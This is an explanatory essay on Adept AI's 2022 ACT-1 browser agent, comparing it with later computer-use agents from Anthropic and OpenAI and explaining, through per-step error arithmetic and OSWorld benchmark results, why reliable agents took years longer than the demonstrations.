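# Adept AI's place in the history of computer-use agents and in debates about agent risk

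## What did Adept build, and what did it say the agent was for?

Adept AI Labs was a San Francisco startup that set out in 2022 to build software that could operate other software for people. In September of that year, before ChatGPT was released, it showed ACT-1, short for Action Transformer, a model that carried out typed requests in a web browser by clicking, typing and scrolling. Such a system is now usually called a computer-use agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a request by operating software step by step, usually through the interface people use. Anthropic released a feature of this kind, called computer use, in October 2024, two years after Adept showed ACT-1, and OpenAI followed with Operator in January 2025.

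### The founders and their complaint

The company launched publicly on 26 April 2022, with $65 million from investors led by the venture firms Greylock and Addition. Adept introduced three founders. David Luan, the chief executive, had led Google's large-model programme and, before that, engineering at OpenAI. Ashish Vaswani, the chief scientist, and Niki Parmar, the chief technology officer, were among the inventors of the Transformer, the 2017 neural network design that GPT-3 and most later language models are based on. Adept also had other co-founders. Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024) reports that Luan and four other co-founders were leaving for Amazon. *A Human-Centric Path to AGI* (Motamedi, 2022), a note by the Greylock partner who had joined Adept's board, gives the size of the whole team at launch as nine. Most of the founding team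 had left Google a few months before.

Their complaint was that Transformers could write and do nothing else. At Google they had trained larger and larger models in the hope of one that would serve every purpose, and had run into the same limit each time. Luan's launch essay gave examples: nobody could ask GPT-3 to book a flight, pay a vendor or conduct a scientific experiment. (The essay survives in an odd place. Zarkesh, Lukyantseva, Bavishi and colleagues copied long stretches of it into the background section of a patent, *Generation of agentic trajectories for training artificial intelligence agents* (2025), which lists Luan among the inventors.)

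Adept proposed to sell "a universal collaborator for every knowledge worker", a phrase from its launch that Clark (2022) quoted in *Import AI 293*. A user might ask it to produce the monthly compliance report or draw stairs between two points in a blueprint, and it would do so using the programs the user already had. Clark, who disclosed that he had worked with Luan at OpenAI, called the company "one bet" on how to make large models useful. That description seems about right, because Adept had shown very little.

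Adept's first demonstration was modest. Kahn (2022), in *A wave of A.I. experts left Google, DeepMind, and Meta*, described a user querying a database online in plain English. The user asked for the name and population of every country, and the software returned a table. Asked for a bar chart, it drew one with far too many bars. The user cut the list to the six largest countries, then typed that the horizontal axis was still hard to read. The software angled the labels, although the user had not told it how to fix the problem. Luan called this climbing "the ladder of abstraction", meaning that the user specifies less and less of the procedure and the software fills in more. Vaswani hoped the software would one day answer a question as loose as how a firm's customers were "churning" with a finished report.

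### How ACT-1 worked

Luan has defined an agent more strictly than most people do. In a March 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he described it as something that takes a goal and correctly completes a workflow of many steps in the minimum number of steps. By that definition, a system that often fails would not count as an agent. Later in 2024, Adept itself used a looser definition that is closer to common usage, "software that can translate user intent into actions".

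Besides a model, an agent of this sort needs observations and an action space. An observation is whatever the agent receives about the current state of the software, such as a screenshot or a structured description of a page. The action space is the set of actions the agent can take. The agent can reach a program through a graphical user interface (GUI), which is the screen of buttons and fields made for people, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs request data or an operation without a screen.

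Nearly everything public about ACT-1's mechanism comes from a few sentences in Adept's *ACT-1* (2022), a blog post of 14 September. The model was a large Transformer connected to an extension for the Chrome browser. In the best-known demonstration, a user asked for a house in Houston for a family of four on a budget of $600,000, and the model worked through the property site Redfin. Adept's description implies a loop like this:

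1. The user types the request into a text box.
2. The extension converts the visible part of the page into what Adept called a custom "rendering", a representation meant to work across different websites. This is the observation.
3. The model takes the request and the observation and selects one of the elements on the page. On a property site that might be the search box or a price menu.
4. The extension carries out the move: a click, some typing or a scroll.
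5. The page changes, perhaps from an empty search form to a list of houses, and the extension produces a new observation.
6. The model selects again, and the cycle repeats until the search is complete.

Adept didn't publish a log of the individual steps, so the search box and the price menu are only plausible examples. It also didn't explain how the model detected that the task was finished.

The repetition in ACT-1's loop matters more than any single step because each move depended on what the page contained at that moment, whereas a recorded script replays the same clicks in the same order and breaks when a button moves. In a May 2022 interview with Tech Brew, *Adept wants to make an AI assistant that just gets you*, Luan drew a related contrast with robotic process automation, the established business of automating office work. In that business, a client hires a specialist firm, has its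 workers document their procedures and then installs custom automation. Adept wanted one model that anybody could use on any program.

Adept's choice of action space was a sensible shortcut. Choosing among the few dozen buttons and fields that a web page may offer is much easier than choosing among the million or so points where a mouse could click on a modest laptop screen. But the shortcut works only where the extension can read the page's elements, and some pages draw their contents as a single picture. Adept (2023) gave Bing Maps as an example when it introduced a successor, ACT-2, which took in the screen's pixels and acted through coordinates and keystrokes. Descriptions of Adept's agent as working from screen images fit ACT-2 but not the September 2022 model.

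### The other demonstrations

The house search was one of six videos in the post. Another showed Salesforce, which many companies use to keep their sales records. Adept wrote that a single sentence replaced a job of "10+ clicks" there. This saved the user effort, but it is impossible to tell whether it also saved time, because Adept had sped up the videos and did not state by how much.

A third video showed the model working in a spreadsheet. Adept wrote that the model drew on real-world knowledge and inferred the user's meaning from context. A fourth showed it working across programs. According to The Decoder's *Startup Adept shows off universal AI software control via text input*, the model searched the classified-ads site Craigslist for a refrigerator under $1,000 and then wrote to the seller through Gmail. This demonstration had the highest stakes of all because a message to a stranger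 is hard to take back.

In the fifth demo, the user asked a question aloud and the model looked up the answer on Wikipedia. A team member posting as gstsdn (2022) explained that the model had to search for Star Wars, pick the film from the various things with that name, find that Mark Hamill played Luke, and then find Hamill's age. gstsdn thought this was the most interesting thing ACT-1 did, because a model that can consult a current source has less need to invent an answer and isn't limited to what was true when its training ended. It could also read a program's documentation when it got stuck during a larger task. These reasons were reasonable, but the demo showed the model answering only one question.

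In the last video, the model added a column to a spreadsheet and got the formula wrong, the user typed a hint, and the model fixed the column. Adept concluded that ACT-1 was "highly coachable" and could correct mistakes after one piece of human feedback. The video shows the model acting on the hint as a further instruction, much as the earlier database software had done with its chart labels. Adept's wording, that the model became "more useful with each interaction", suggests a stronger claim, that it would avoid the same error the next day with a different user, but the company did not describe any mechanism by which a correction would last.

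### General intelligence as whatever people do at a computer

Adept aimed to build general intelligence as well as to save people clicks. In its ACT-1 post, it argued that general intelligence is most clearly understood as the ability to do "anything a human can do in front of a computer", and that a model trained on every existing software tool, API and web application was a practical path to it.

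The reasoning is roughly that people have spent decades putting their skills into software, so a model that can operate the software does not have to learn those skills from scratch. Many kinds of work also use the same few mouse and keyboard actions, so a model that learns those actions and the tools should be able to do much of that work. And because the goal is a list of things people demonstrably do, a company can check its progress against actual jobs, which is harder when the goal is defined in terms of minds.

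In 2024, Luan told Latent Space that he disliked definitions built on replacing people, such as outperforming them at economically valuable tasks, because they take for granted what role people will have. He considered his own definition "super tractable", with a ready-made environment for practice and a supply of examples, since people use computers all day. He also insisted that the agent must work through the GUI, saying that workflows in which every step has an API "add up pretty close to zero". This was a change of emphasis from the launch, when Motamedi had credited decades of API-building with making the idea possible.

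Adept's argument is weakest where it moves from operating every tool to doing anything a person can do with them. Somebody who knows every menu in a spreadsheet program may still be unable to prepare a company's accounts. Adept implied that the model would get its knowledge of the world elsewhere. In an interview summarised by Back (2022), in *How Adept AI Is Building General Intelligence to Enhance Human Performance*, Luan said that ACT-1 had learned from the background knowledge on the internet as well as from examples of computer use. That is a fair reply in principle, but six short videos could not show how far the combination would go, which was still an open question in 2022.

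This definition covers most office work, including programming, bookkeeping, design and correspondence, but leaves out manual work. Luan told Latent Space that robotics fascinated him, but that as a business it looked more like "zero sum" job replacement. The boundary is less clear than it sounds, because software can also have physical effects, as when one Adept customer's workflow ended with the dispatch of a truck.

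Adept also meant people to decide which tasks are worth doing. Luan expected jobs to shift from execution towards "what should I be doing and why", and the launch material put people "in the driver's seat". Taken literally, though, the definition includes deciding what to do next, since people do that in front of a computer too. The examples also leave unclear which decisions stay with people. Property sites let a user filter by price and bedrooms but not by family, so either a person or the software has to decide what a family of four needs. In the Tech Brew interview, Vaswani imagined a request that left even more to the software. It would find a time when a group of friends could see the latest Marvel film, pick a cinema at some optimal distance from everyone, buy the tickets and email the group. A person would still choose the outing, but the software would make almost every later decision,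 including the one to spend money.

### What Adept did not disclose

Adept never gave ACT-1's size, described its training data in any detail or published a success rate. The missing success rate is the most serious omission. Reliability is how often an agent completes the same kind of task correctly over repeated attempts, and a video of one success doesn't show that. The model may have found the Houston house on every attempt or on one in twenty. Luan later said that ACT-1 had shown generalisation across different workflows, but judging that claim would require knowing which websites the model was trained on and how it performed on others.

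There is little public information about how Adept trained its agent. The fullest account of what it did is Luan's remark to Back about internet knowledge and examples of people using computers. Four months before ACT-1, the founders told Tech Brew that they planned to use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, together with instructional videos, message boards and tutorials. Nothing published confirms that Adept trained ACT-1 this way.

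The patent *Generation of agentic trajectories for training artificial intelligence agents* is far more detailed. It describes a recorder, placed between a user and a program, that intercepts each click, saves the state of the screen just before it, and translates the click into a command that an agent could issue. The recorder then stores the screen state and the command together as a training example. The patent does not establish that Adept trained ACT-1 this way. The eight preliminary applications behind it all date from March and April 2024, and their titles refer to later Adept projects. None of them mentions ACT-1.

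Adept's September 2022 post announcing ACT-1 promised an "upcoming technical post" that would go into "much more detail", but it seems never to have appeared. Adept's own index of its blog, which runs from April 2022 to August 2024, goes straight from the announcement to a January 2023 article on FlashAttention, a method for training Transformers faster, and no later entry returns to the subject. Adept did publish the architecture and a table of benchmark scores for Fuyu-8B, a small model for images and text, when it released the model in October 2023. It first gave a reliability figure for its agents a month later, when it wrote that enterprise customers saw more than 95%. The figure was for ACT-2, on workflows that Adept had worked with those customers to set up.

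## How much of Anthropic's computer use and OpenAI's Operator did ACT-1 anticipate?

ACT-1 anticipated the purpose of the later products and the step-by-step loop they run. However, Adept gave ACT-1 a description of the web page and had it choose among the page's elements, whereas Anthropic gave Claude screenshots and a mouse pointer. OpenAI did the same with Operator three months later.

The main public account of Anthropic's computer use is *Developing a computer use model*. For Operator, the main accounts are OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which describes the underlying model, and *Operator System Card* (2025), which covers safety. The table compares the three systems at release.

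| | ACT-1 (September 2022) | Claude's computer use (October 2024) | Operator (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Custom rendering of the visible page | Screenshots | Screenshots |
| Action space | Elements on the page | Mouse coordinates and keys | Mouse coordinates and keys |
| Disclosed training | Internet knowledge and examples of computer use | Practice on a few simple programs, without internet access | Supervised learning, including human demonstrations, and reinforcement learning |
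| Reach | Chrome | A whole desktop, which the developer supplies | A browser, though the model can also operate a desktop |
| When the user is consulted | Clarifying questions planned for later | No fixed point announced | Before actions such as placing an order or sending an email |

### Screenshots, pixels and reasoning

A model that works from screenshots has to determine exactly where to click, a problem ACT-1 never faced. Such a model may recognise the Save button and still click beside it. Anthropic trained Claude to count how many pixels across and down to move the pointer, and called this skill critical. It compared the difficulty to the trouble language models have counting the letters in "banana".

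The programmer Simon Willison tried the feature on the day of its release. In *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024), he explained that the developer's software sends Claude a screenshot, Claude returns a command with coordinates, and the software moves the pointer. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not supply reliable coordinates. Anthropic instructed the model to aim for the centre of a button and, if a click did nothing, to shift the pointer a little and try again.

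Anthropic trained Claude to use a computer with only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and kept it off the internet during training for safety reasons. Claude still learned to turn a written request into a series of steps in other software, and to retry when it met an obstacle. The most likely explanation is that Claude already had most of what it needed, including a general knowledge of how software works, and that the training mainly taught it to apply that knowledge using a mouse. Adept had made a similar bet in 2022. The explanation remains a guess, because Anthropic did not publish an experiment that separates the effect of the training from that of Claude's existing knowledge.

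Operator's model runs a cycle of perception, reasoning and action. It takes in each new screenshot along with the earlier ones, writes out its reasoning about what it has seen and done, and then chooses to click, scroll or type. It repeats this until it judges the task complete or needs the user. Adept had described the perception and action steps for ACT-1, but no written reasoning between them.

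OpenAI also said that supervised learning, in which the model learns to reproduce correct examples, taught it to read a screen and click accurately, while reinforcement learning taught it to reason, recover from errors and adapt to surprises. This division makes sense because competent people make few mistakes when they demonstrate a task, so their demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from them.

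Operator was closer than Claude to ACT-1 in what it could control, since both Operator and ACT-1 worked in a browser. Claude could use any program on the machine, and Willison had it compile a C program and install video software. ACT-1 had no equivalent of Operator's request for confirmation before sending an email. Adept hoped that its model would later ask users to clarify what they wanted, which is useful but doesn't prevent a mistake in the final step of a clearly worded request.

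### What was new in ACT-1

Having AI operate a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks was an old idea by 2024. In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a platform on which programs received the pixels of a screen and responded with keystrokes and clicks. It was mostly games, but MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016) reported that it also included browser tasks such as filling out forms. OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, thought these tasks could lead to an AI that did everyday chores.

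The browser tasks were called World of Bits. For the paper *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) paid crowdworkers to write questions and record how they answered them on real websites. They saved the web traffic so that agents could practise on a copy that did not change. Agents trained by imitating people and by reinforcement learning completed a range of the tasks. But the project had only 17 hours of human data, and agents trained by imitation alone solved just 5% more tasks than agents that acted at random, according to Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022) in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*.

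*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-3, a text-only browser. At each step the model received a summary of the question, the current page and its progress, and issued one of ten commands, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage. The researchers trained it on about 6,000 human demonstrations. They then collected some 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, and used it to pick the best of up to 64 attempts. Judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. ACT-1's Wikipedia demonstration, nine months later, involved much the same kind of task but no such measurements. ACT-1 could also fill in a form or write to a seller, which WebGPT had no commands for.

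The closest predecessor to ACT-1 came from DeepMind in February 2022, seven months earlier. Humphreys and colleagues collected 2.4 million demonstrations from 77 people, about 6,300 hours of work, on 104 small browser tasks known as MiniWob++. They used imitation and reinforcement learning to train one agent on all the tasks together, and it matched the average human score. The agent acted through a mouse and keyboard, a more general action space than Adept's. The researchers chose these controls partly so that the agent could learn directly from people's recorded actions, and partly because they expected the controls to carry over to programs outside the browser.

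One of their tests helps explain why Adept chose differently. The DeepMind agent received both the screen image and the page's structure, the list of elements that a browser keeps for every page. Performance fell by 75% when the researchers removed the structure, and by much less when they removed the image. In 2022, an agent got far more from a page's structure than from its image, so a company that wanted a working demonstration had good reason to build on the structure.

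ACT-1 was new in its combination of a large model, an ordinary browser, real commercial websites and everyday requests, which Adept presented as the beginning of a product. Earlier agents had worked on miniature pages, saved copies of websites or a text-only browser. The loop of observing and acting, the use of human examples and the ambition to operate any software were all older. ACT-1 added less to the science than its predecessors had, because DeepMind and OpenAI published their methods and scores and Adept did not.

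### Adept's own move to screen images

The case for page descriptions soon weakened. *From Pixels to UI Actions* (Shaw, Joshi et al., 2023) presented Pix2Act, a Google agent that received only screenshots and acted only through a mouse and keyboard. It was built on a model trained to reconstruct a page's simplified code from a partly hidden screenshot. In tests with imitation learning, this training raised the score on MiniWob++ from 17.1 to 66.5 out of 100. The full agent, which also learned from its own successful attempts, outperformed human crowdworkers on the 59 tasks tested. On a more realistic shopping site, it still trailed larger models that read the page's code.

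Adept moved in the same direction. In October 2023 it released Fuyu-8B, which its blog described as a small version of the model behind its product. Many models that handle images have a separate component, an encoder, that processes the image before the language model does. Adept's *Fuyu-8B Model Card* describes a simpler design, in which the image is cut into patches that enter the model row by row, much as words do, with a marker at the end of each row. The model can therefore accept images of any size. This helps an agent because screens come in many shapes and small labels blur when software shrinks the image.

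ACT-2, the screen-reading successor to ACT-1, followed a month later. In January 2024 Adept (2024) announced a larger model, Fuyu-Heavy, and called its understanding of user interfaces the "killer feature". Adept said that it had connected its agents to the digital world with ACT-1, and that with Fuyu-8B it had found a model design that would scale. Adept therefore combined screenshots and coordinates about a year before Anthropic released that combination, but it did so in ACT-2 rather than ACT-1.

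### One interface for everything, or code

Adept, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted an agent that works through the screen for the same reason. Programmers have to build an API for each program, and often don't, but nearly every program has an interface for people. An agent that can use those interfaces can in principle operate nearly all software. Anthropic said that developers had been making tools to fit the model, and could now "make the model fit the tools". OpenAI emphasised the "long tail" of tasks for which nobody will write a special connection. Adept's reasoning, according to an article on Fuyu-8B in Towards AI, was that much business software lacks a comprehensive API.

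The argument also counts against ACT-1's design, which needed page elements that software could read. Shaw and colleagues pointed out that mobile apps often hide their structure from other programs, and that a web page's code may not match what appears on screen.

The opposing argument is that buttons and menus are designed for human eyes and hands, which a program does not have. Axios' *Bots venture beyond the text box* predicted in October 2024 that it would eventually make more sense for AI to bypass the human interface and work "code-to-code". OpenAI's own tests of Operator supply some of the best evidence for this. In one, the agent had to find a particular Ebola genome in an online archive and report its first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but misread or miscounted the letters every time. When it needed a password-like key from the screen, it almost always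 read the characters off the image instead of copying and pasting them. It created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, against 86% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had adapted the task to a graphical desktop for Operator, but the gap is consistent with the other failures.

Anthropic combined screen control with code from the beginning. According to *Claude Controls Computers*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, computer use came with a text editor and a command line as well as the mouse and keyboard. Claude could write and run a short program and put the results in a spreadsheet without clicking through every cell. Anthropic has continued to invest in screen control, and in February 2026 it bought Vercept, a startup working on computer use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic acquires Vercept to expand the capabilities of AI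 computer use* reported the reasoning that some problems in live applications are "impossible with code alone".

The mixed approach seems right, and it weakens Luan's case for insisting on the screen. Even if hardly any workflow has an API at every step, an agent can use code for the steps that have one and the screen for the rest, so screen access is most valuable for the steps without an API.

### Did ACT-1 influence the later products?

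VIPS's *Adept ACT-1*, an educational web page, states that ACT-1's vision "directly informed" Anthropic's computer use, OpenAI's Operator and Google's similar Project Mariner. The claim could be true, but the page offers no evidence for it. Its two listed sources are Adept's 2022 announcement, which predates all three products, and coverage of Adept's deal with Amazon.

The most direct evidence that ACT-1 influenced these products would be an acknowledgement from their developers, but neither company's launch documents mention Adept. Anthropic credited its own earlier work on tool use and on models that handle images. OpenAI credited "years of foundational research" on combining perception with reasoning. Companies rarely acknowledge competitors in product announcements, so the omission is only weak evidence against influence.

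Staff moves are stronger evidence of influence. Most of the people known to have left Adept went to Amazon. Four co-founders, Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot, went there with Luan, according to AWSInsider's *Amazon Snags Top Execs from AGI Startup Adept* (2024), and a few other employees joined them. If ACT-1 has a direct descendant, it is therefore more likely to be Amazon's later agent, Nova Act, than Operator.

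One founder did join Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that the company had recently hired Niki Parmar, Adept's first chief technology officer. Stackforce's career profile, *Niki Parmar*, dates the move to January 2025, three months after computer use came out, and lists her work there as reinforcement learning research. She may have influenced later versions, but there is no sign that she worked on the first. Vercept, which Anthropic bought to improve computer use, came from a different background. GeekWire reported that its first institutional backer was the AI2 Incubator in Seattle.

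The known link between Operator and earlier work is within OpenAI. Reiichiro Nakano, one of WebGPT's three equal lead authors, is among the people OpenAI thanked for contributing to Operator's system card. None of the seven people Adept credited as Fuyu-8B's authors appears there. The system card is a safety document and doesn't list everyone who built the model, so an Adept engineer could have worked on Operator without appearing in it. Even so, Nakano's involvement in both WebGPT and Operator is a more concrete connection than anything known to link Operator to Adept.

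Shared technique is the weakest evidence that ACT-1 anticipated the later products. Like ACT-2, they use screenshots and mouse control, but OpenAI had used those techniques in Universe six years before ACT-1, and DeepMind and Google had published detailed methods. ACT-1 differed in its page rendering, which the later products lack and which Adept never explained well enough for anyone to copy.

ACT-1 could plausibly have influenced Anthropic and OpenAI in a looser way. It publicly demonstrated an attractive idea, and people at both companies probably saw it. It may have persuaded some of them that such a product was worth building. That would make Adept an early and visible advocate of computer-use agents, a much weaker claim than "directly informed" suggests.

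### Adept's four forecasts

Adept also predicted how people would use computers "a few years from now". Four years later, in late 2026, the record of those predictions is mixed.

Adept expected most interaction with computers to take place in natural language, and graphical interfaces to seem as archaic as landline phones. People now give computers many instructions in ordinary sentences, but they still use buttons and menus. Microsoft's assistant, Windows Copilot, has a feature that reads the screen and guides the user through a task step by step, such as making a bubble graphic in PowerPoint, but the user still does the clicking. Computer-use agents give software makers another reason to keep their graphical interfaces, since the agents depend on them too.

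The second forecast was that beginners would become power users with no training. Operator did not achieve this in January 2025. When OpenAI tested it on finding a concert hall to rent in London, it succeeded in eight of ten attempts if the request spelled out the hours and mentioned the site's filters, and in three of ten if it didn't, so it helped to know the website already. Models have improved greatly since, but organisations are still paying for expertise. Anthropic is investing $100 million to train 10,000 engineers to deploy its systems by the end of 2027. Those engineers are specialists, so the programme is little guide to whether somebody who wants a spreadsheet formatted needs training, but "no training required" was wrong for large organisations.

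Adept's third prediction was that manuals and help pages would be for models, and that people would never again search a forum to learn how to do something in Salesforce. This was half right. A person who is stuck can ask an assistant instead of looking for the relevant page, and Copilot's guided steps serve as a manual. But those steps are still documentation for a human reader.

The last forecast, that AI would speed up breakthroughs across all fields, has held up best. In biology, for example, Claude discovered a new enzyme system with only high-level direction from Anthropic's scientists. Adept had expected such advances to come from "action transformers" like ACT-1. In its short summary, Anthropic credits Claude, a general-purpose model, and does not mention whether it operated any software through a screen.

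## Why did dependable agents take years longer than the demonstration?

A product has to work nearly every time, which is much harder than getting the one good run needed for a demonstration, because even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a task.

### Ten clicks at 95%

Suppose a task takes ten clicks and an agent gets each click right 95% of the time. The task succeeds only if all ten clicks are right, so the chance of success is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. To succeed in 90% of runs, the agent would have to get about 98.95% of its clicks right. That means cutting its errors from one click in 20 to about one in 95. Longer tasks are harsher still:

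| Steps in the task | Success at 95% per step | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step | Accuracy per step for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% | 98.95% |
| 30 | 21% | 74% | 97% | 99.65% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% | 99.89% |
| 300 | almost 0 | 5% | 74% | 99.96% |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning one mistake doesn't change the chance of another, and that any mistake ruins the run. Neither assumption holds for real agents. Their errors tend to cluster, because an agent that can't operate one site's calendar will fail there repeatedly while doing well elsewhere. An agent that gets every click right on half its tasks and 90% of clicks right on the other half still averages 95% per click, but it completes about 67% of ten-click tasks.

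Recovering from mistakes makes a bigger difference. An agent that opens the wrong menu can often close it and try again. If it gets 5% of its clicks wrong but notices and repairs four out of five mistakes, only 1% of its clicks do lasting damage, and its success rate on the ten-click task rises from 60% to 90% without more accurate clicking. Claude could already notice and repair some of its mistakes in 2024. OpenAI found that Operator's model scored higher when it was allowed more steps, some of which may have gone to repairs, though extra steps also give a slow agent time to finish. ACT-1, by contrast, had needed a typed hint to fix its spreadsheet formula. Some mistakes, such as sending an email in error, can't be undone.

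### Two searches on Redfin

Adept's best-known video showed ACT-1 completing one search for a house in Houston on Redfin. Adept had not published a count of successes and attempts, but OpenAI published one for its agent Operator in January 2025. One test asked Operator to search Redfin for a townhouse in Seattle with at least three bedrooms and two bathrooms, an energy-efficient design, a price between $600,000 and $800,000, and a size close to 1,500 square feet. Operator succeeded in three of ten attempts. It succeeded in all ten attempts at each of two other tasks, entering a seven-item shopping list in the to-do app Todoist and building a Spotify playlist of popular songs from the 1990s.

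Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 11% to 60%, and ten in ten with a rate as low as 72%. The difference between the house search and the shopping list is still probably real, because if the two tasks were equally hard, a split at least as uneven as three against ten would occur about three times in a thousand.

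This doesn't mean ACT-1 was better at Redfin than Operator. Adept chose which run to show, the Houston request had fewer conditions, and ACT-1 received a description of the page's elements, while Operator had to work from screenshots. Operator might well have found the Houston house every time, and ACT-1 might never have completed the Seattle search.

Operator's results depended on more than the number of clicks. Entering seven groceries takes many clicks, but they repeat the same few steps, so an agent that can add one item can add the others. OpenAI noted that the model struggled with interfaces it had seen little of in training, and it succeeded in only four of ten attempts at a text-formatting task in an online HTML editor. The Seattle search also required the agent to keep track of more conditions. If a listing mentioned solar panels only in its description, setting the filters correctly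 would not have been enough.

### From 15% to 90% on OSWorld

The most widely quoted measure of progress is OSWorld, a benchmark that the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024. It tests agents on a working Linux computer with tasks such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation. People succeed on about 72% of the tasks. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 14.9% for Claude, nearly double the 7.7% of the next-best model that worked from the screen. OpenAI's model reached 38.1% three months later. Anthropic (2026) reported 72.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, so a general-purpose model had matched people about three and a half years after ACT-1. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows that by August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the specialised system Intelligence-Indeed Agent had reached 90.2%.

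Some of that rise may come from changes to the test. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark task by task, found that a July 2025 release changed most of the instructions and grading programs, and that the maintainers later changed about another 10% of the instructions. Fixing a broken task raises scores even if agents have not improved. About 10% of the tasks still had serious errors, and a similar share depended on live websites that can change at any time.

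The scores also measure more than the ability to use a screen. An agent can do about 15% of the tasks by typing commands in a terminal, and for another 30% it can replace much of the clicking with a short program. Epoch AI thought guessing what an ambiguous instruction meant was sometimes the hardest part of a task. The two reviewers disagreed, for example, about whether an instruction to align a text box was clear enough to follow.

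The tasks are also short, and the median one takes at least six actions. If every task took exactly six, and the assumptions of the ten-click example held, Claude's 14.9% would mean getting about 73% of actions right, and 72.5% would mean about 95%. The conversion is crude, since agents in practice take many more steps than the minimum, but it suggests why an agent that scores as well as people can still disappoint a user with a longer job.

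An OSWorld score also doesn't measure reliability. An agent that scores 75% may complete the same three-quarters of the tasks every time, or it may complete every task three times out of four. The first agent is much more useful, because its user can learn which tasks to give it. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in a single run, and one run isn't enough to tell which kind of agent it is.

OSWorld grades only the final state of the computer, so an agent that opens ten wrong menus can still get full marks. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) also grades the intermediate steps, dividing more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test, against 83.4% on OSWorld. The faults Dong found in various models included misplaced clicks, which Anthropic had worked hard to prevent two years earlier, and actions unrelated to the current subgoal.

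### When the work takes an hour

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the XLANG Lab's second benchmark, tests the longer jobs that Adept had in mind. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expense claim. The agent must read the firm's guidelines, match receipts in an email account to charges in a bank account, find the employee's details in an old report, notice a new email that arrives partway through and changes the claim, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 steps per task. If it could not recover from mistakes, it would have to get about 99.97% of those steps right to finish 90% of the tasks.

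Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested in June 2026, completed 20.6% of the new tasks, though it had scored 83.5% on the older benchmark. The grading programs check an average of about 27 points per task, and when partial credit was given for each point, the model scored 54.8%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

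These results also show how far real agents depart from the ten-click example. If an agent passed each of 27 checks independently with a probability of about 55%, it would almost never pass them all, yet Opus 4.8 passed every check on a fifth of the tasks. Its successes and failures must therefore cluster heavily. Getting one thing right probably helps with the next, and some tasks suit the agent better than others.

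By this stage, agents had bigger problems than basic clicking. They forgot conditions the user had set, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. They devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from and repairing mistakes. That is a small share given how much recovery can achieve, although an agent that made few mistakes would also spend little time on repairs.

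Progress since June has been fast. In early December 2026, the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark, listed Claude Opus 5 with 44.3% of tasks fully completed and a partial score of 77.7%. That completion rate is more than double the best in June, but it still leaves more than half of the tasks unfinished. The comparison is rough, because the same leaderboard lists another run of Opus 5, also at maximum effort, that completed only 31.4%. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, also warns that the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in both tasks and grading.

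### Lee's "dead end"

Some critics thought the whole approach was a mistake. The journalist Timothy B. Lee spent a week with three computer-use agents, from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese startup Manus, and judged none close to ready for real use. *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end* (Lee, 2025) describes giving a 16-item shopping list to OpenAI's Operator, the best of the three. Operator read "(5)" after bananas as 15 and left Cheerios off the list. After Lee corrected it, it put 13 of the 16 items in the online cart. A second attempt went worse, because the site logged the agent out halfway through and the agent then wrongly reported that some items were not available for delivery. Filling the cart took more than 30 minutes and several interventions, compared with under four minutes when Lee did the same order by hand.

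Lee expected developers to fix the slowness and the mistakes, so better scores don't refute the argument. Lee's main point was that using a website through an agent would not be much better than using it directly. A person who can fill a cart in four minutes has little to gain from explaining the job to software and then checking the result.

How much time an agent saves depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose an order takes four minutes to place by hand, and the user spends one minute checking the agent's version and redoes it by hand if it is wrong. The agent then saves time on average if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. If checking takes three minutes, it has to succeed more than 75% of the time. Zvi Mowshowitz proposed to "trust but verify": inspect the basket closely at first, and only glance at the total after five correct orders in a row. One reader answered that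 checking a full basket can be more tiring than filling it. Five correct orders are also weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that gets one order in ten wrong still has a 59% chance of getting five in a row right.

OpenAI's safeguard for Operator involved the same trade-off. According to thezvi's summary of the safety tests, the model made errors on 13% of standard tasks, and asking the user to confirm important actions cut the error rate by about 90%. Much of that reliability therefore depended on the user checking the model's actions.

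In later evidence, agents look more useful for long jobs than for short errands. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch page for that model, reports a partial score of 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that work offline, at roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation of its speed. The median for a skilled person on the full set is about 1.6 hours. An agent that does most of an hour-and-a-half job in 40 minutes, while the user does something else, could be worth having even if the user has to finish the rest. OpenAI also wrote that the model could do many time-consuming errands "faster than you can", and showed edited clips of it doing so, labelled as such in a footnote. OpenAI gave the real elapsed times, which Adept had not done in 2022.

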